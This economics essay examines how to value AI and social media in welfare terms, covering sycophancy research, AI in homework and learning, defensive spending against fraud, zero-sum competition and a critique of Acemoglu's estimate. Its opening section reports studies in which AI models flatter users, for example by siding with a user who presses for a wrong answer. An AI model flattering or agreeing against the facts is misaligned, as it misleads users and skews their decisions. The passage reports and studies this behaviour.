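AI systems often agree with users or flatter them when a franker answer would help more. Researchers call this sycophancy. If users value agreement for its own sake, the rise in their WTA reflects a real benefit, as it would for a good joke. But WTA overstates the benefit when users mistake the agreement for good advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. Yet those who used it to improve their emails produced writing of about the same quality as users of the other versions, and those who discussed politics with it changed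 their minds about as often. Each of the two studies had roughly 50 people per version, so they could have missed moderate differences. On this evidence, users rated a more reliable assistant lower, with no sign that it served them worse in these tasks.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that flattery misleads people. Its 1,500 participants faced 30 kinds of decision, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they leaned, and some then consulted an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected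 people to move further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that users expect flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the facts that come with it. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic than usual, its advice did less to bring people together. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Participants whose behaviour the AI endorsed were about 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. Across this and two related experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

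Cheng and colleagues compare a flattering AI with a critical one, which shows the harm flattery does. Conlon and Schwardmann also compare AI with no AI, which is the choice people face when survey researchers offer them money to give AI up. Their evidence suggests that users value access to AI fairly accurately for ordinary decisions, though a franker assistant might be worth more. Some of the harm in a quarrel also falls on the person who never gets the apology, and even a well-informed user's valuation would not include it.

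People also don't want unlimited flattery. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people chose an affirming AI over neutral and challenging ones, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them. But Naveed and Fain found that making a model more flattering than usual did not raise its ratings.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, fewer than one in a thousand conversations for the most common type.

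Ratings fell well below average when users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. People who know that a product has hurt them rate it lower, so a valuation survey would capture that harm. It would miss the harm to people who are still deceived, and would count their satisfaction in full.

### Homework that teaches less

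Researchers can check users' beliefs against results most easily in learning, because tests measure the outcome. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, but hardly changed among ten-year-olds.

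On supervised tests with randomly assigned questions, students' odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would once have answered correctly, about 64% would now. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A student who looked only at finished homework and unsupervised scores would think things were going well.

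An earlier randomised experiment had a similar result. Rismanchian and colleagues report that Bastani and co-authors (2025) had about 1,000 students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered marks on a later unaided exam by 17%.

AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About three-quarters of the gain remained a week later. Students who had AI explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had it write for them produced slightly better essays on the day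 but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

The results probably differ because the students behaved differently. The undergraduates worked with proctors in the room and knew that their pay depended on an upcoming test, while students doing homework at home mostly need to finish it. Two students can therefore ask for the same sum to give up the tool even though it helps one much more than the other.

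A fall in test scores doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. A student who needs one mathematics course to become a nurse may be happy to learn less algebra in exchange for free evenings. To show an error, researchers have to ask students what they believe, as Contractor and Reyes did. Students who had used AI in the experiment estimated its effect on their scores about correctly, and the subgroups that gained most also thought they had gained most. Students who had not used it overestimated its benefit. These results give some reason to trust experienced users' valuations, although these students had just taken a test, which gave them better information than most people have.

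### The case for taking people at their word

If users' own judgement doesn't count, someone else has to judge for them, and the Facebook study shows the problem with that. Leaving Facebook made people a little happier but less well informed, and a person who would rather know the news than feel slightly better is not making a mistake. An official who subtracted the gain in happiness from Facebook's value would be overruling that person's choice.

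There is also no agreed replacement. Ruan proposes measuring value by what something adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, including their health, relationships and freedom of action. Someone would have to decide what belongs on the list, how much of each item is enough and how to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Ruan deliberately gives no formula and leaves those choices for later. Sharma and colleagues avoid a fixed list by judging conversations against each user's own values, but a single transcript rarely reveals those values. They also acknowledge that high ratings for conversations in which the AI takes over a decision may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

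People can misjudge what helps them when they buy products, not only when they use free ones or answer surveys. GDP counts cigarettes and alcohol at the price people pay, whether or not they regret buying them. Someone who rejects willingness to accept (WTA) because of such misjudgements has the same reason to distrust market prices.

Defenders can add that valuations rise with use, as the Stanford surveys found for AI. This shows that the answers aren't purely random, but habit or poor self-control could also explain the pattern, because both raise use and valuation. The match between the undergraduates' believed and measured gains is better support for the defenders' case.

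### Checking the answers

Researchers can ask people for a second valuation after a period without the product, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. This corrects for people who didn't know that the first days would be the worst. A third valuation, some weeks after they return, would help to separate the two explanations for the Facebook result. If valuations recover, people had lost a habit, whereas if they stay low, people had probably learned something. The method is slow and expensive, and it leaves out anyone who refuses to stop. It also can't remove the pressure from other people's use, because friends and colleagues keep using the product.

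A cheaper check is to ask how much people wish they used. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, note that many people report spending more time on social media than they would prefer. If value falls steadily with use, as in the video feed example, the answer converts directly into a correction:

Share of the benefit lost = (excess use / wished-for use)²

Someone who watches for 100 minutes but wishes it were 90 loses only about 1% of the benefit, while someone who wishes it were 50 loses all of it. The correction therefore matters mainly for people who use a product nearly twice as much as they want to. People may not act on the wishes they state, so a limit that someone sets on their own phone and keeps to is more convincing than a survey answer.

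For misperceived effects, researchers can measure what the product does and adjust:

Corrected WTA = stated WTA − (believed effect − measured effect) × value per unit

Suppose a student wants $60 to go a month without AI. Of this, $50 is for the 10 points she believes it adds to her exam mark, at $5 a point, and $10 is for the time it saves her. If trials find a gain of 6 points, the corrected value of AI to her is $40. If they find a loss of 4 points, it is −$10, so she would be better off without it. People can also misjudge the time saved. Trials measure average effects, and the effect on her could be quite different. The correction requires her to put a dollar value on a point, and people may have no idea what value to give outcomes such as loneliness.

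None of these corrections settles what to do when the product has changed what the person wants. A trial that assigns products at random can at least show how much of the demand is new. Kirk and colleagues found that the wish for AI companionship was about 6 points higher among people who had used a warmer model for a month, but they found no such effect a month after a single conversation. Whether to count those 6 points as a benefit is a moral choice, like whether to count the thieves' $3,000 in the invented town.

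## Defensive spending and zero-sum competition

Someone who pays $8 a month to screen out cloned-voice calls may understand the service and be right to buy it, but she is still no better off than before the calls began. Correcting her valuation of the service for mistaken beliefs would not change it, because she has made no mistake. Economists have tried for decades to exclude such defensive spending from measures of welfare, but they still disagree about which spending counts as defensive.

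### Regrettable necessities

Nordhaus and Tobin (1972), in *Is Growth Obsolete?*, rearranged the US national accounts into what they called a measure of economic welfare. Among other changes, they removed spending that gives no direct satisfaction but is a "regrettably necessary" input to activities that do. They excluded personal business expenses and a fifth of transport spending, their guess at the cost of commuting, from household spending. They also excluded items such as defence, diplomacy, police and sanitation from government spending. Together these rose from 8% of gross national product (a close relative of GDP) in 1929 to 16% in 1965.

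"Is Growth Obsolete?", by William Nordhaus and James Tobin, uses defence as its main case. American military spending rose from $0.5 billion to $50 billion between 1929 and 1965, but nobody believed that the country had become a hundred times more secure. More likely, international relations had worsened and weapons had changed, so the same level of security cost far more. Nordhaus and Tobin compared this to a bad harvest. Statisticians record the smaller crop without blaming the farmers, and a welfare measure should likewise record a more dangerous world. They accepted that once the danger exists, people may be better off with an army than without one.

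The term "defensive expenditure" has an uncertain origin. *The origins of research on defensive expenditures*, an interview with the German economist Christian Leipert, credits him with introducing the concept in the 1970s, but an American national accountant was already ridiculing it as a "disabled veteran" by 1973. *Social Costs of the Economic Process and National Accounts* (Leipert, 1989) gives the term a narrower meaning, counting spending that only reduces, neutralises or repairs the damage done by economic growth itself. This definition includes an air filter in a polluted city but excludes a winter coat. The paper also examines the evidence that such spending takes up a rising share of national product over time.

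The best-known index that subtracts defensive spending is the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), which starts from household consumption, adds items such as volunteer work and deducts various social and environmental costs. The University of Vermont's *2018 VT Genuine Progress Indicators Report* (2018) calculates the GPI for Vermont. It deducts spending on sewers, septic tanks and catalytic converters because that spending prevents harm. It also deducts divorce costs, an average of $9,363 a couple, on the grounds that a divorce only restores an earlier level of well-being, though it notes that at least half of the people who divorce would probably call the money well spent.

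They also deduct the cost of crime, $231.5 million in 2015, and describe police and courts as "defensive and remedial". They multiply the number of offences by an estimated cost for each, from $3,888 for a theft to $9.9 million for a murder. Vermont had ten murders that year, which account for about 43% of the total. Because the figure is based on offences, it leaves out spending on prevention. If a household buys a lock that stops a burglary, the index rises both because consumption goes up and because the cost of crime goes down.

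Hawaii also includes damage from crime among the social costs in Hawaii DBEDT's *HI GPI*, its official version of the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI). Davey and Wootton quote three GPI advocates who wrote in 2007 that Americans incur nearly $40 billion a year in crime-related costs and that GDP counts this as a gain. This often-repeated claim is partly wrong, because the $40 billion includes lost and damaged property. GDP counts spending on locks, alarms and replacements for stolen goods, but not the value of the stolen goods themselves.

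Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi were more cautious in their commission's 2009 report on measuring economic performance. They gave prisons and commuting as examples of defensive spending, but acknowledged that any list would be open to dispute. They suggested looking at household consumption instead of all final spending, which would automatically leave out prisons and armies, and treating some other defensive spending, such as health care, as investment.

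### The choice of baseline

All these schemes subtract spending that only restores an earlier state, so their results depend on which earlier state one chooses.

Juster (1973), in *A Framework for Measuring Performance*, used heating and air conditioning to show that the same spending can count as a benefit in one comparison and a cost in another. If one American family can afford heating and air conditioning and another can't, the first has more of something both want, and its spending fairly measures the difference. If an American is compared with someone in the Virgin Islands, the American's spending only buys a comfortable temperature that the islander gets free.

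Medical spending has the same ambiguity. A course of antibiotics returns a patient to the health she had last month, so a rule that subtracts defensive spending would subtract its price. But compared with a patient who caught the same infection in 1900, she has gained years of life. Nordhaus and Tobin avoided the question by treating medical spending as investment in people's capacity to work and assuming that it brings no direct satisfaction, an assumption they called extreme.

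Locks seem an easier case, since Juster held that locks, guards and police maintain people's security as repairs maintain a building. But he added a point missing from the rule: if locks only keep crime from getting worse, subtracting their cost understates the loss, because the harm from the remaining crime should be subtracted too. In the invented town, residents pay $4,000 for call screening and still lose $3,000 to scammers.

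A spam filter shows how to make the rule usable. Compared with the early 1990s, before bulk email, the filter's whole price is defensive. Compared with last year, when there was just as much spam, none of the price represents a new harm. Suppose a household pays $40 for security software one year and $60 the next. If the number of scam attempts has doubled and as many get through as before, the extra $20 is defensive. If attempts are unchanged and the new program stops twice as many, the extra $20 has bought a real improvement. For growth figures, then, the amount to subtract is the rise in spending that a rise in the threat has caused:

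Change in welfare = change in consumption − extra spending caused by a greater threat − change in the harm that still gets through

A statistician needs counts of attempted and successful attacks, as well as sales figures for security software, to work this out. Juster similarly proposed that accountants use crime rates and fire losses to judge what police and fire services achieve, instead of measuring the services by what they cost.

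George Jaszi, who called defensive expenditure a disabled veteran, replied for the accountants. He worked at the Office of Business Economics, which compiled the US accounts at the time. He wrote that food defends people against hunger, clothing against cold and religious spending "against the fires of hell". If bakers had baked more loaves, he wanted to be able to report that bread production had risen without first investigating people's appetites. He asked whether a textile worker's productivity should drop to zero when she moves from making suits to making uniforms. He also argued that commuters get the clean air and quiet of a suburb for their money.

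Jaszi's bread example is a good argument against removing all spending that meets a need, but a weaker one against removing only the yearly change in that spending, because appetites stay roughly constant and the number of fraud attempts does not. If a parasite doubled everybody's appetite, few people would call a doubling of bread production progress. His point about commuters is harder to answer, because one payment can buy both protection and a new benefit. A security program may also store passwords, for example, and no market price shows how much of the payment went to each.

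Nordhaus and Tobin say that a welfare measure should record a worsening environment, "perhaps unlike a production measure". Jaszi was concerned with the production figures, and objected above all to cutting items out of them because that would destroy information about what the economy makes. Official accountants could meet both demands by leaving GDP unchanged and recording protective spending in a separate table.

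### AI fraud and the spending against it

The UK Home Office's *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* separates costs in anticipation of crime, such as burglar alarms, from costs as a consequence of it, such as stolen property. GDP includes the alarms but not the stolen property.

The news site The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. The theft adds nothing to any country's GDP, but spending in response may. For example, if customers buy devices to store their coins at home, GDP counts those purchases.

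Counting the whole $6.3 billion as AI fraud would be wrong. Binance's own investigation, according to Futurism, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Without the tool, the thieves might have stolen nothing or might have found another way in, so the share due to AI could be anywhere from none to all of it.

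National figures raise the same problem. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, a third more than the year before. Cloned voices and fluent phishing emails may have contributed to the rise, but most of the 2024 total can't be an effect of generative AI, because reported losses had already grown from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Losses grew by about 43% a year over those three years and by about 27% a year over the next two. AI could still have added to losses despite the slowdown, since the pandemic had pushed many people online and losses might otherwise have levelled off. The reported totals also leave out many victims who never complain to the FBI.

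In 2024, Deloitte published a widely quoted forecast that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the total losses Americans reported to the FBI that year, whether or not the criminals used AI. The $40 billion therefore seems to be a forecast for all fraud, and anyone who quotes it as the cost of AI fraud is also counting fraud that doesn't involve AI.

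Spending on information security shows no obvious break from its earlier trend either. Gartner, a research firm, estimated worldwide spending at $193 billion in 2024 and $213 billion in 2025, and forecast $240 billion for 2026. That is growth of about 10% in 2025 and a forecast 12.5% in 2026. In 2018, before deepfakes were a widespread concern, the firm put that year's growth at 12.4%. A simple way to estimate AI's contribution is to extend the earlier trend and attribute any excess to AI. Here the excess is about zero, but changing the assumed trend by one percentage point changes the estimate by roughly $2 billion a year. AI may also have made defence cheaper, which would hide a rise in the threat.

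The defensive spending that AI adds is easier to separate out where a seller charges extra for AI protection. García Mathewson (2025) reported in CalMatters that the California State University system paid Turnitin, a company that checks student work, more than $1.1 million that year. About 15% of this, $163,000, was for detecting AI-written text. The rest paid for plagiarism checks, which most campuses had been buying since well before ChatGPT.

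The price of a defence can also leave out the harm it causes. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven AI-text detectors, which wrongly labelled an average of 61% of them as machine-written. Detectors have changed since, but spending on detection doesn't measure the harm to a student who has to prove that she wrote her own essay.

### Competition for a fixed prize

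Spending by scammers and call-screening companies can cancel out, and so can spending by honest parties. In zero-sum activity, one party gains only what another loses, so together they are worse off once the resources they used are counted.

Fred Hirsch, a British economist, explained in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why rising incomes don't remove such contests. Positional goods, as he called them, are inherently scarce because their value depends on other people not having them. Examples are a senior post, a secluded house or a place at the top of the class. A richer country can produce more cars for everyone but can't put everyone in the top tenth. When more people take degrees, employers ask for higher ones, and a student may then need an extra qualification for a job her parents got without it. GDP includes all her tuition as output, though part of it is defensive spending. Resilience's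 *Wealth, illth, and net welfare* compares the pursuit of relative income to a football stadium where everyone stands up and nobody sees better than when all were seated.

The economist Robert Frank compares such contests to arms races. His example in *The Darwin Economy* (2011) is the antlers of bull elk. Bulls with bigger antlers win fights for mates, so antlers grew over the generations until they made it hard to escape from wolves among trees. If all antlers shrank by half, every bull would be safer and the same bulls would still win the fights, but no bull would gain by being the only one with smaller antlers. Parents who pay more for an AI subscription when other teenagers have one are in a similar position.

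In *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), William Baumol argued that every society has ambitious people, and that its rules determine whether they get rich by inventing things, by capturing existing wealth, or by destroying it. In imperial China the surest route to wealth was to pass the examinations for government office and then profit from the post. In medieval Europe it was often private war. Changing the rules moved talent between these uses without changing the amount of it.

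Whether AI is productive, unproductive or destructive, in Baumol's terms, depends on how people use it. The same language model can translate a manual, polish one of a hundred applications for the same job, or write a script for a fraudster.

### Trading speed, cover letters and campaign videos

The best measurement of a zero-sum race comes from a study of high-frequency trading that predates today's AI. When a share's price moves in one market, computers elsewhere race to trade at the old price before the firms quoting it can cancel. The winners profit at the expense of firms that were too slow. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut a signal's round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Once every serious firm had paid for the faster line, none was ahead, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete.

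Ordinary market records include only successful trades, so they don't show who lost a race between high-frequency traders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange messages that also included failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race a minute for a typical FTSE 100 share, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses.

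The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible price step, but together the races were worth around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The researchers estimated that a market design without such races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The $5 billion is a transfer between traders and investors, and the waste is what firms spend on speed to win it. The study does not measure that spending directly, but competition should push it towards the value of the races.

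Job applications are a closer match for AI, and the evidence on them is mixed. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, ran an experiment with nearly half a million people on an online labour market. Software improved the writing in some of their CVs, and those people were 8% more likely to find work. Employers were no less satisfied with them afterwards. The researchers conclude that clearer writing helps employers see ability that was already there. But both groups were looking for work on the same platform, so some of the jobs won with the software's help may otherwise have gone to applicants without it.

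In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how large language models affected written job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where clients hire freelancers. They scored how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before large language models, clients were willing to pay noticeably more for a freelancer with a tailored application, because tailoring took effort and able workers were more willing to make it. Afterwards, clients no longer paid more. The researchers then used a model of the market to simulate hiring if written applications lost all value as a signal of ability. The ablest fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

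The two results are compatible. Help with writing is useful to an employer when the writing describes the applicant, but harmful when the employer judges the applicant by the effort behind it. Freelancer.com's clients seem to have been judging effort. The second study's figures come from a simulation of an extreme case, and employers can rely on work samples, reviews or interviews instead. These also cost money, and part of that cost is defensive.

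Elections look like a pure case of zero-sum competition because the number of seats is fixed. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 US midterms, according to one count that Nieman Lab reported that month. This was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which must have been only about $60,000. The $187 million exaggerates what AI added, because it is the cost of showing the advertisements, and campaigns bought airtime long before they could generate videos. It was also less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, had forecast for the whole election cycle.

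About 90% of the AI advertisements in 2026 came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party, so this was not yet a two-sided arms race. If AI videos win votes, the parties may use them more equally in the next election. But the videos may win few votes. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on votes in general elections is zero, though those experiments predate AI video.

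Political advertising can still affect voters as well as candidates. An advertisement that gives voters true information about a candidate benefits them whoever wins, and a deceptive one harms them. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% did not carry an AI disclosure. One showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he had never given. GDP does not capture these benefits and harms, because national accountants class political parties as non-profit institutions and value their output at cost. A video that persuades nobody therefore adds as much to GDP as an equally expensive one that informs a million people.

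### One user against all users

The zero-sum part of an activity is the part of one person's gain that disappears when everyone else does the same. Researchers could test for this by estimating what a tool is worth to the only person who has it, and then what it is worth per person when everybody has it, counting gains and losses to people who don't use it. Both figures would exclude the tool's price.

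Zero-sum share = 1 − (gain per person when everyone has it ÷ gain to one person who has it alone)

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 identical jobs, and getting one is worth $10,000 to an applicant. Without AI, each has a 20% chance. A $20 AI tool saves each user $40 worth of writing time. If only one applicant has it, her better letter raises her chance to 23%, which is worth $300, so her total gain is $340. The other 99 applicants together lose that $300, about $3 each, which is too little for any of them to notice.

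When all 100 buy the tool, the letters improve together and everyone's chance returns to 20%. What remains depends on how employers respond.

| When all 100 applicants use the tool | Gain per applicant, before the price | Zero-sum share | Total gain after paying for the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $40 | 88% | +$2,000 |
| Employers spend $4,000 more on screening | $0 | 100% | −$2,000 |
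| Better letters improve matches by $10,000 | $140 | 59% | +$12,000 |

In the top row, 88% of a single user's gain is zero-sum, but the tool still leaves people better off because the time it saves is worth more than the tool costs. A high zero-sum share therefore doesn't prove that an activity lowers welfare. In the middle row, employers can no longer trust the letters, so they pay to interview more people, a cost the table spreads over the applicants. The bottom row fits the CV experiment, in which better writing made ability easier to see.

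Sales of the tool are $2,000 in every row. A survey of consumer surplus would be further off. If giving up the tool while the others kept it would cut an applicant's chance to 17%, she would ask for $320, net of the tool's price, to stop using it. The surveyors would report a surplus of $32,000 for the group, sixteen times the true gain in the top row.

Researchers can estimate whether helping some people compete harms others by varying how many people in a market get help. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with job-search assistance for educated young people in France. They randomly assigned 235 local areas to offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible jobseekers, then chose at random who would be offered it. Eight months later, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than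 those in the same areas who were not. But jobseekers who missed out in areas with a lot of assistance did worse than similar people in areas with none, especially where jobs were scarce. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit, although a trial that only compared people within the same area would have made it look successful.

The same design would suit AI job-application tools, with separate cities or occupations as the markets. It works less well when everyone competes in a single national market, as traders and political parties do. It also covers only a period of months, and some effects take longer. If clearer applications persuade employers to fill posts they would have left empty, more than 20 jobs are available and the zero-sum share falls.

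The test also works only if it includes everyone the race affects. As with the coding assistant, buyers may gain what competing sellers lose. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found a similar benefit in trading, where the spread of automated trading on the New York Stock Exchange made large companies' shares cheaper to trade. Aquilina and colleagues looked for waste in the final few millionths of a second, when a firm that reacts sooner beats its rivals even though the price would have been right almost immediately anyway.

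## Acemoglu's estimate of output that lowers welfare

Some output leaves people worse off than if nobody had produced it. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu tried to estimate how much of this output AI might add. In his illustration, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of GDP. He calculated the loss by applying results from the TikTok and Instagram experiment with American students to several whole industries, and correcting the inputs changes it a great deal.

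### When a new task is bad

In Acemoglu's model, the economy makes a single final good by carrying out a range of tasks from 0 to N. AI can take over existing tasks, help workers do them better or create new ones, which raises N. New tasks usually make people better off, but some earn revenue by manipulating or attacking people. He calls these "bad tasks", and his examples are deepfakes, misleading digital advertisements, addictive social media and AI-powered cyberattacks.

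He defines welfare as W = C − E, where C is consumption and E is the harm that prices leave out, measured in the same units. The effect of adding a task is then:

dW/dN = dY/dN − dE/dN

The first term on the right is the extra output from the task, and the second is the extra harm. A task is bad only if the harm is larger than the output. An app that adds $53 of output and $20 of harm leaves people $33 better off. If it does $72 of harm, they are $19 worse off, though measured output rises by $53 in both cases.

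The formula treats all the extra output as consumption. If companies spend part of it on data centres, people consume less of it, and a smaller harm is enough to make the task reduce welfare.

### The calculation, line by line

Acemoglu first adds up the revenue of activities in which AI could create bad tasks.

| Item | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google and YouTube) | $307 billion | 1.09% |
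| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | $130 billion | 0.46% |
| TikTok, Snapchat and X | $23 billion | 0.08% |
| Social media and digital advertising | $460 billion | 1.64% |
| IT security | $78 billion | 0.28% |
| Attackers' spending, assumed to be a third of that | $26 billion | 0.09% |
| Total | $564 billion | 2.0% |

He then needs the harm per dollar of revenue, which he takes from a 2023 draft of the student experiment. On average, users wanted $53 a month to stop using TikTok or Instagram, and would have paid $19 a month to have everyone in their network stop. He assumes that the companies could turn the whole $53 into revenue. Users would then be $72 a month worse off than if the platforms didn't exist, but $53 of that would go to the companies, leaving a net loss of $19, or about 36 cents per dollar of revenue.

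Multiplying 2% by 0.36 gives 0.72%. The May 2024 draft and the version that *Economic Policy* put online in 2024 both misprint this result as 0.072%, but the introduction and conclusion of the *Economic Policy* version give the correct figure.

In the published experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues report lower valuations, averaging $51 for access and −$15 for existence among users. These figures reduce the ratio to 0.29 and the loss to 0.59% of GDP. Including non-users lowers the average existence value to −$26 and raises the loss to about 1% of GDP. Acemoglu excluded non-users because students without an account probably feel the effects of social media more than other adults do.

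The average also combines two very different ratios, 0.44 for TikTok and 0.13 for Instagram, and the Instagram estimate is not clearly different from zero. Giving the two apps equal weight is hard to justify when Meta earns about eight times as much as TikTok's US business.

### Whose revenue, and from what

The figures for Meta and Alphabet are worldwide totals from the companies' annual filings, although the calculation divides them by US GDP. The TikTok figure covers only the United States. Alphabet's report for 2023 attributes 47% of its revenue to the United States, and applying that share to Meta as well would cut the 1.64% to about 0.8%. Sales to foreign advertisers can count as US exports, so some of them arguably belong in the GDP gain, but the harm would then fall on users abroad.

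Alphabet accounts for two-thirds of the social media and advertising total, but much of its business has little to do with social media. Its 2023 revenue includes $33 billion from cloud computing, and most of the rest comes from search. It also owns Google Maps and Waze, two of the three navigation apps that Bursztyn and colleagues used for comparison. Users valued the apps' existence at $17 and their own access at $49, a ratio of +0.35. Applying that ratio to all of Alphabet would be as arbitrary as applying the TikTok ratio to search, but it would turn Alphabet's part of the loss into a gain of about 0.4% of GDP.

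| Version of the calculation | Revenue, share of GDP | Loss per dollar | Welfare, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Acemoglu gives it | 2.0% | 0.36 | −0.72% |
| With the published valuations | 2.0% | 0.29 | −0.59% |
| Also with US revenue only | 1.2% | 0.29 | −0.35% |
| Also without Alphabet and security | 0.3% | 0.29 | −0.09% |

The last row is too low as an estimate of harm from social media because it leaves out YouTube.

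Much of the revenue also predates generative AI. Meta and Alphabet together earned about $375 billion in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The 2% therefore measures the current size of some industries, and AI would have to create bad tasks on the same scale again to add that much. AI may be responsible for some of the existing revenue, since the recommendation systems behind the feeds are a form of AI, but the calculation can't separate that part.

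The apparent gain of 2% is doubtful too, because advertising and most of the security software that firms buy are intermediate goods. If a shoe company advertises more and charges more for the same shoes, statisticians count the price increase as inflation, and real GDP stays the same. In Acemoglu's model, by contrast, there is one final good, and any revenue from a new task adds to it. In the official accounts, bad tasks could lower welfare without raising real GDP much.

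### Harm per dollar and harm per user

Companies collect far less than $53 per user each month. TikTok's US revenue was $16 billion a year, and the company said in 2024 that it had about 170 million American users, which comes to about $8 a month each. Acemoglu notes that if companies collect less than $53, the damage per dollar of revenue is higher than 0.36.

The welfare loss from TikTok could be far higher than Acemoglu's ratio implies. The average user would pay $24 for a four-week closure. Multiplying that by 13 four-week periods and 170 million users gives a loss of $53 billion a year, or 0.19% of GDP. Counting all of TikTok's revenue as pure gain still leaves a loss of $37 billion, while Acemoglu's ratio applied to the same revenue gives less than $6 billion.

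The larger figure assumes that every American user feels as these students did and would pay the same amount again every four weeks, which is unlikely. But the comparison shows that revenue is a poor guide to harm. The calculation probably understates the harm from TikTok and overstates the harm from Google, and the two errors may not cancel.

The ratio is even less relevant to security, because nobody asked companies what they would pay for a world without hackers. Compared with that world, the whole cost of defence is a loss, as are the resources attackers use and any damage they cause. The loss is therefore at least a dollar per dollar spent on defence, which would be 0.37% of GDP instead of the 0.13% that the borrowed ratio implies. However, an estimate of AI's effects should include only spending that AI causes, and security spending has so far shown no clear break from its earlier trend.

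### What the critics say

In the Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Tyler Cowen objected that Acemoglu's paper gives no empirical argument that most new AI goods are harmful. He also doubted the parallel with social media, arguing that people use the image generator Midjourney because it is fun, rather than wishing it didn't exist and using it only because their friends do.

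Later evidence supports Cowen for some products and Acemoglu for others. The parents who would pay more for an AI subscription when other teenagers used AI seem to be in a trap, though nobody has measured it in dollars. Nobody has found a similar trap for image generators or translation tools. Cowen's example of a valuable new product was Character.AI. The survey that linked using it for companionship to lower well-being doesn't refute him, because it can't show which caused the other.

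Cowen's other main objection is that the paper leaves out good new tasks. Like Hicks, he treats a new good's arrival as a fall in price, which can be worth much more than a small saving on something people already do. The Stanford estimate of consumer surplus from AI tools, $172 billion, gives some idea of what is missing. It equals about 0.59% of GDP, the same size as the loss in the second row of the table. The estimate has problems, including that it measures access value, but the match shows that whether the total is positive or negative depends on which new goods one counts.

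Acemoglu accepts that good new tasks could matter more than cost savings. He imagines an electrician who gets reliable advice on a fault she has never seen, or a teacher who can see which pupils are stuck on which part of a lesson. He gives three reasons for leaving such tasks out:

- They are hard to measure.
- The industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data.
- The better uses may require new institutions and regulation.

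Cowen thinks the second reason is simply wrong. The first applies equally to bad tasks, and Acemoglu gave a number for those.

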